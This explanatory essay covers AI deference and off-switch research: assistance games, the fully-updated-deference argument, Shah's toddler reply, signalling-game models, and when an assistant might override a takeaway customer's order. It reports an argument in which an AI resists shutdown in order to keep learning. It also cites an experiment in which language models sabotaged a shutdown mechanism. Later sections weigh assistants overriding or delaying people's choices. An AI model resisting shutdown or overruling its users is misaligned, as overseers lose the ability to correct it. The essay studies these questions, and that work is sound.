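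If either player knows everything relevant that the other knows, that player can safely make the decision alone. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, it is harder to predict how more information will affect how often the assistant defers to the person. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the person the exact version made the assistant ask less often, because the pair could use a better plan with fewer questions. Letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can also reduce deference.

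The takeaway customer and the assistant are in a similar position. The customer knows how they feel tonight, and the assistant has their sleep records. The assistant could show the customer all the records and let them decide, but few people would want to read fifty nights of sleep data before ordering dinner.

Garber and colleagues also consider a person who infers nothing from the fact that the assistant is asking. Giving this person better information can make the pair do worse, so an assistant that optimized only for results might keep the person ignorant. Their examples prove that these effects are possible, but how often they arise in practice is an open question.

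### What happens when the assistant has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the assistant's deference depends on its uncertainty, which shrinks as it learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this defeats the plan to make AI systems safe by making them unsure of their goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's group at Berkeley. In 2015, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues had instead tried adjusting an AI's goal so that it would accept being switched off. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this at best made the AI indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

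The argument begins with an AI that considers three goals equally likely to be right and believes that people know which one is. It starts to pursue the first goal, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that the right goal is one of the other two. Suppose a compromise between those two would score 40 whichever is right, while people would score 60 without the AI because they know the right goal. The AI should then let them switch it off, even if it is much more capable than they are.

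But the AI could also avoid being switched off, study people until it knows the right goal, and then pursue that goal itself. If this would score 90, it is better than shutting down. The AI can resist before it finishes learning, because it can already foresee that it will learn.

A designer might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't find out which goal is right. Arbital replies that an AI will defer to people only if it expects them to act on the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. If it could learn nothing from their behaviour, it would have no reason to defer. It would average over the remaining possible goals and behave as though it had a fixed goal. It would also resist changes to how it learns, since a different method might lead it to a different goal.

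The danger is an AI that has learned all it can and still has the wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It isn't sure which colour that is, so it has a reason to listen to people about the colour, but not about whether to make paperclips.

### Shah's toddler

Shah accepts that an assistant of this kind might not let people switch it off, but he doesn't consider that a flaw in itself. If a toddler in a rage wishes its parents were dead, devoted parents won't kill themselves, because that would obviously be bad for the toddler. In a similar case in the off-switch paper, a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They say this is because the toddler's reasoning is limited, so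 it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

Shah also sees nothing wrong with an AI that eventually pursues a fixed goal. He argues that people distrust fixed goals because they expect designers to get them wrong, but that a well-specified assistant, with the right range of possible goals and an exact model of people, would keep learning until it got the goal right.

Shah concedes that nobody knows how to meet those conditions, and that assistance games may leave very little room for error. A slightly wrong model of people might produce a slightly wrong goal, and a powerful AI could do terrible damage with it. He isn't certain of this, because people give so much evidence that they don't want to be murdered that a model would have to be badly wrong to miss it. Another researcher answered that the evidence is weaker if it comes only from what people do, since hardly anything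 a person does today affects the distant future. Shah replied that any realistic assistant would also learn from what people say, although it couldn't trust all of it.

The two sides disagree mainly about what an off switch is for. Both expect a well-specified assistant to do well and a badly specified one to resist correction. Shah's toddler example shows that overruling someone can serve them. But many researchers who raise the objection want an off switch because they expect the specification to be wrong, and an assistant that defers only while it has something to learn doesn't give them one. Parents also have better grounds for confidence than any AI, since they were toddlers themselves and have seen many others grow up glad that adults overruled them.

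### Bounded rationality and options a person can't rank

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds learning to the original game. The person first sends the assistant a set of their choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The assistant uses these choices to estimate the person's tastes, then decides whether to replace their usual recipe with a new one, keep the old one or let them decide. In the model, a person with bounded rationality makes random mistakes, mostly when choosing between recipes they like almost equally.

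| | Assistant is certain of the person's tastes | Assistant is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if the uncertainty outweighs the errors |

Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations in which each assistant learned from 30 noisy choices. An assistant that kept only its single best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred. Three others that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and they differed little from one another. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't build assistants on models that give only a single best estimate, as standard neural networks do.

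The simulation had to come out this way, because an assistant that is certain it's right can't expect to gain from asking. The advice is sound for assistants that decide purely by expected value, but the proof doesn't cover an assistant that a developer has trained to ask before doing certain things.

Questions also take up the person's time. If each question lowers the customer's payoff by c, the assistant in the dinner example should defer only when 10(p − q) is greater than c. When the assistant is 60% confident and the customer is right 80% of the time, asking gains 2, so it isn't worthwhile if the interruption lowers the payoff by 3. Benavoli and colleagues find that even a small penalty for asking is enough to stop an assistant that is certain from deferring to a perfectly rational person. They advise people who value their off switch not to penalise the assistant for asking.

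*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) covers people with incomplete preferences, who can't rank some options. In feedback training, a rater who must pick between two answers they can't rank may choose one today and the other tomorrow. That rater will look irrational to an assistant that assumes people can rank every option.

An assistant that assumes one option must be better for a person could stop deferring where deference is most appropriate. If Joe's values don't settle whether he should have cake or fruit, he might choose cake half the time. The assistant will then treat him as no more reliable than a coin toss (p = 0.5) and overrule him on any slight preference of its own, even though it knows no better than Joe which he should have. Benavoli and colleagues would let people answer that they can't choose, and would represent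 their tastes with several reward functions.

The paper also proposes that an instruction to shut down should have lexical priority, which means the assistant considers it before anything else and uses its other goals only to choose among the actions that comply. If obeying the instruction were merely worth 100, the assistant would ignore it for a task worth 101, but with lexical priority no task is valuable enough to override it. This would give the critics a switch that doesn't depend on the assistant's uncertainty, but the designer would still have to decide whose instruction counts, so that the toddler couldn't stop the car on the motorway.

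Developers would also have to make sure that the assistant follows the rule. The paper cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though developers use the system prompt for instructions that should take precedence.

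### Informing, advising, delaying and overriding

In the off-switch game, the assistant can only stay silent or veto the person's decision, but an assistant that disagrees with the takeaway customer's nine o'clock order has milder options than a veto.

| Response | What the assistant does | What it has to be right about | What the customer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Mentions that they slept badly after the last three chickens | The facts, and which of them matter | Anything |
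| Advising | Recommends the light meal and explains why | What probably suits this customer | Anything, after hearing an opinion |
| Delaying | Holds the order for twenty minutes | That the urge will pass and waiting does little harm | Get the chicken, later |
| Overriding | Brings the light meal | What the customer really wants tonight | Complain, or get rid of the assistant |

In the formulas above, overriding relies on the assistant's judgement instead of the customer's, while the other three responses try to improve the customer's. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the light meal is better, and the customer is right 70% of the time. Overriding is worth 6 and deferring is worth 5. But if a reminder about sleep raises the customer's accuracy to 85%, informing them and then deferring is worth 6.5. The assistant should find out how much a reminder helps before it considers overriding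 anyone.

An assistant can steer a person while informing them, because it chooses which facts to mention. Reporting the bad nights but not the pleasant evenings would be accurate but one-sided. A delay can also have the effect of a veto if the restaurant closes at half past nine.

Overriding an order is different from disabling the off switch. An assistant could bring the light meal against the customer's wishes and still let them cancel it, change its settings or delete it. The toddler in the car has no off switch, but a parent or the car's operator should have one. An assistant that overrules individual orders but always lets people dismiss it can do only limited harm before somebody notices, so the case for allowing dismissal is much stronger than the case for obeying every order.

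### Better off by whose judgement

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend steering people towards better choices without forbidding anything. The aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard seems right for an assistant too, because it rules out imposing the designer's idea of a good life.

Acting against a person's request works well when their judgement is stable. If a takeaway customer says at breakfast, at lunch and at nine in the evening that they would rather not have chicken on weeknights, but orders it anyway, the order conflicts with the view they have held all day. An assistant that delays the order or hides the app's late-night offers makes them better off by their own judgement.

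The standard gives two answers for someone who approves of the salad at breakfast and resents it at nine. Asking them afterwards doesn't show which answer is right, because the assistant may have changed their judgement, as it did with Alice in Carroll and colleagues' example. Asking what they would say with perfect information and self-control relies again on the imaginary inner agent that Infante and colleagues criticised.

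Robert Sugden, one of Infante's co-authors, objects that the standard assumes people have a settled judgement, which they often don't. Anyone who then chooses which of their judgements counts is using his own view of what is good for them while claiming to use theirs. Sugden would rather judge an arrangement by the opportunities it gives people to get whatever they turn out to want, and leave them responsible for how they use those opportunities.

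Sugden's objection seems correct for a customer who is of two minds, and it should stop an assistant from overriding them. It is less convincing when the customer has asked for help. If a customer says at breakfast, "Don't let me order chicken tonight," and then orders it at nine, an assistant that obeys the order also takes sides, because it lets the later self cancel the earlier one's decision. One compromise is to refuse the order but let the customer lift the block with a day's notice. The customer then gets the help they asked for if they are only tempted tonight, and misses one chicken dinner if they have changed their mind.

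### Reasons to defer even at a cost

An assistant that believes it knows better may still be right to defer, because its stated confidence doesn't include the chance that its whole model is wrong. Suppose it reports 95% confidence, but models of this kind are badly wrong for some customers, and are then right only 40% of the time. If m is the chance that the model is badly wrong, the probability that the assistant's proposal is good is 0.95 − 0.55m, which falls below the customer's 80% once m exceeds about 27%. The assistant can't easily estimate m itself, since a bad model will often fit the customer's orders well. Designers have to estimate it from how such models have performed with other people.

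The size of a possible loss matters too. If a bad decision loses L instead of 10, the assistant should defer when L × p × (1 − q) exceeds 10 × q × (1 − p). If the assistant is 95% confident (q = 0.95) and the customer is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), that happens when L is more than 47.5. So an assistant that could reasonably swap someone's dinner without asking should ask before it sells their house, even if it is equally confident. An assistant that never asks also receives no vetoes, which are its best warning that something is wrong.

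People often want to run their own lives even when they run them badly. The assistant can allow for this by including autonomy in θ as something the person values. Overruling a customer who is right 80% of the time gains 1.5 per evening at 95% confidence, so if their dislike of being overruled is greater than 1.5, the assistant serves them better by deferring. But this calculation lets a big enough benefit outweigh autonomy. Someone who thinks adults have a right to decide what they eat will reject it, because they think the assistant shouldn't override a competent adult's dinner order however much better the salad would be. Anthropic's and OpenAI's written principles come close to this position for decisions that mainly affect the person making them.

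Finally, people learn from their own mistakes. Suppose again that the assistant is right 80% of the time and the customer 70%, so that overriding is worth 6 an evening and deferring 5. If the customer makes their own choices and sees the results, their accuracy might rise steadily to 90% over 100 evenings, which would make deferring worth 7. With deference, they lose about 25 in total over the first 50 evenings and recover it over the next 50. After that they are better off by 1 every evening, and they also choose better when the assistant isn't there. This argument fails if the customer doesn't learn, and somebody who has regretted the same order for ten years is unlikely to learn in another 100 evenings.

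### Evidence that would justify less deference

Whether an assistant should overrule a customer depends on how often it is right when they disagree. High overall accuracy isn't enough, because most of the assistant's correct predictions will be about orders they agree on. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, the customer is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 38% of evenings, and the assistant will be right about 63% of those times. Even if someone could tell each time who had been right, it would take roughly 110 disagreements, or nearly ten months of dinners, to have a good chance of distinguishing that record from a coin toss.

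A developer could start collecting such evidence without giving the assistant new power. For a trial period, the assistant would record what it would have done and then obey. This would show how the customer felt about the dinners they ordered, but not how they would have felt about the alternatives. With the customer's agreement, the assistant could then bring its own choice on a random half of the evenings when the two disagreed. The researchers should ask the customer about each dinner at several times of day, without saying who chose it, and include a group that received only reminders. If reminders worked as well as overriding, there would be no reason to override.

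A good record with dinners would be weak evidence about careers or medical treatment, where the customer may make different mistakes and the assistant may lack different facts. It would also be weak evidence if the customer's circumstances had just changed.

Evidence that a person lacks the capacity to make a decision can come from experience with other people. Keeping a toddler away from a car's off switch doesn't require ten months of data, because much wider experience shows that toddlers can't judge when to use it. The same reasoning can apply to an adult who is temporarily delirious, but not to one who is just tired and wants chicken.

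An advance request from the takeaway customer would be better evidence than any of this. Suppose they ask the assistant to refuse chicken orders on weeknights, knowing they can withdraw the request with a day's notice, and after a month they say they still want the arrangement, both at breakfast and at nine in the evening. The assistant can refuse tonight's order without working out which of their judgements is the true one.
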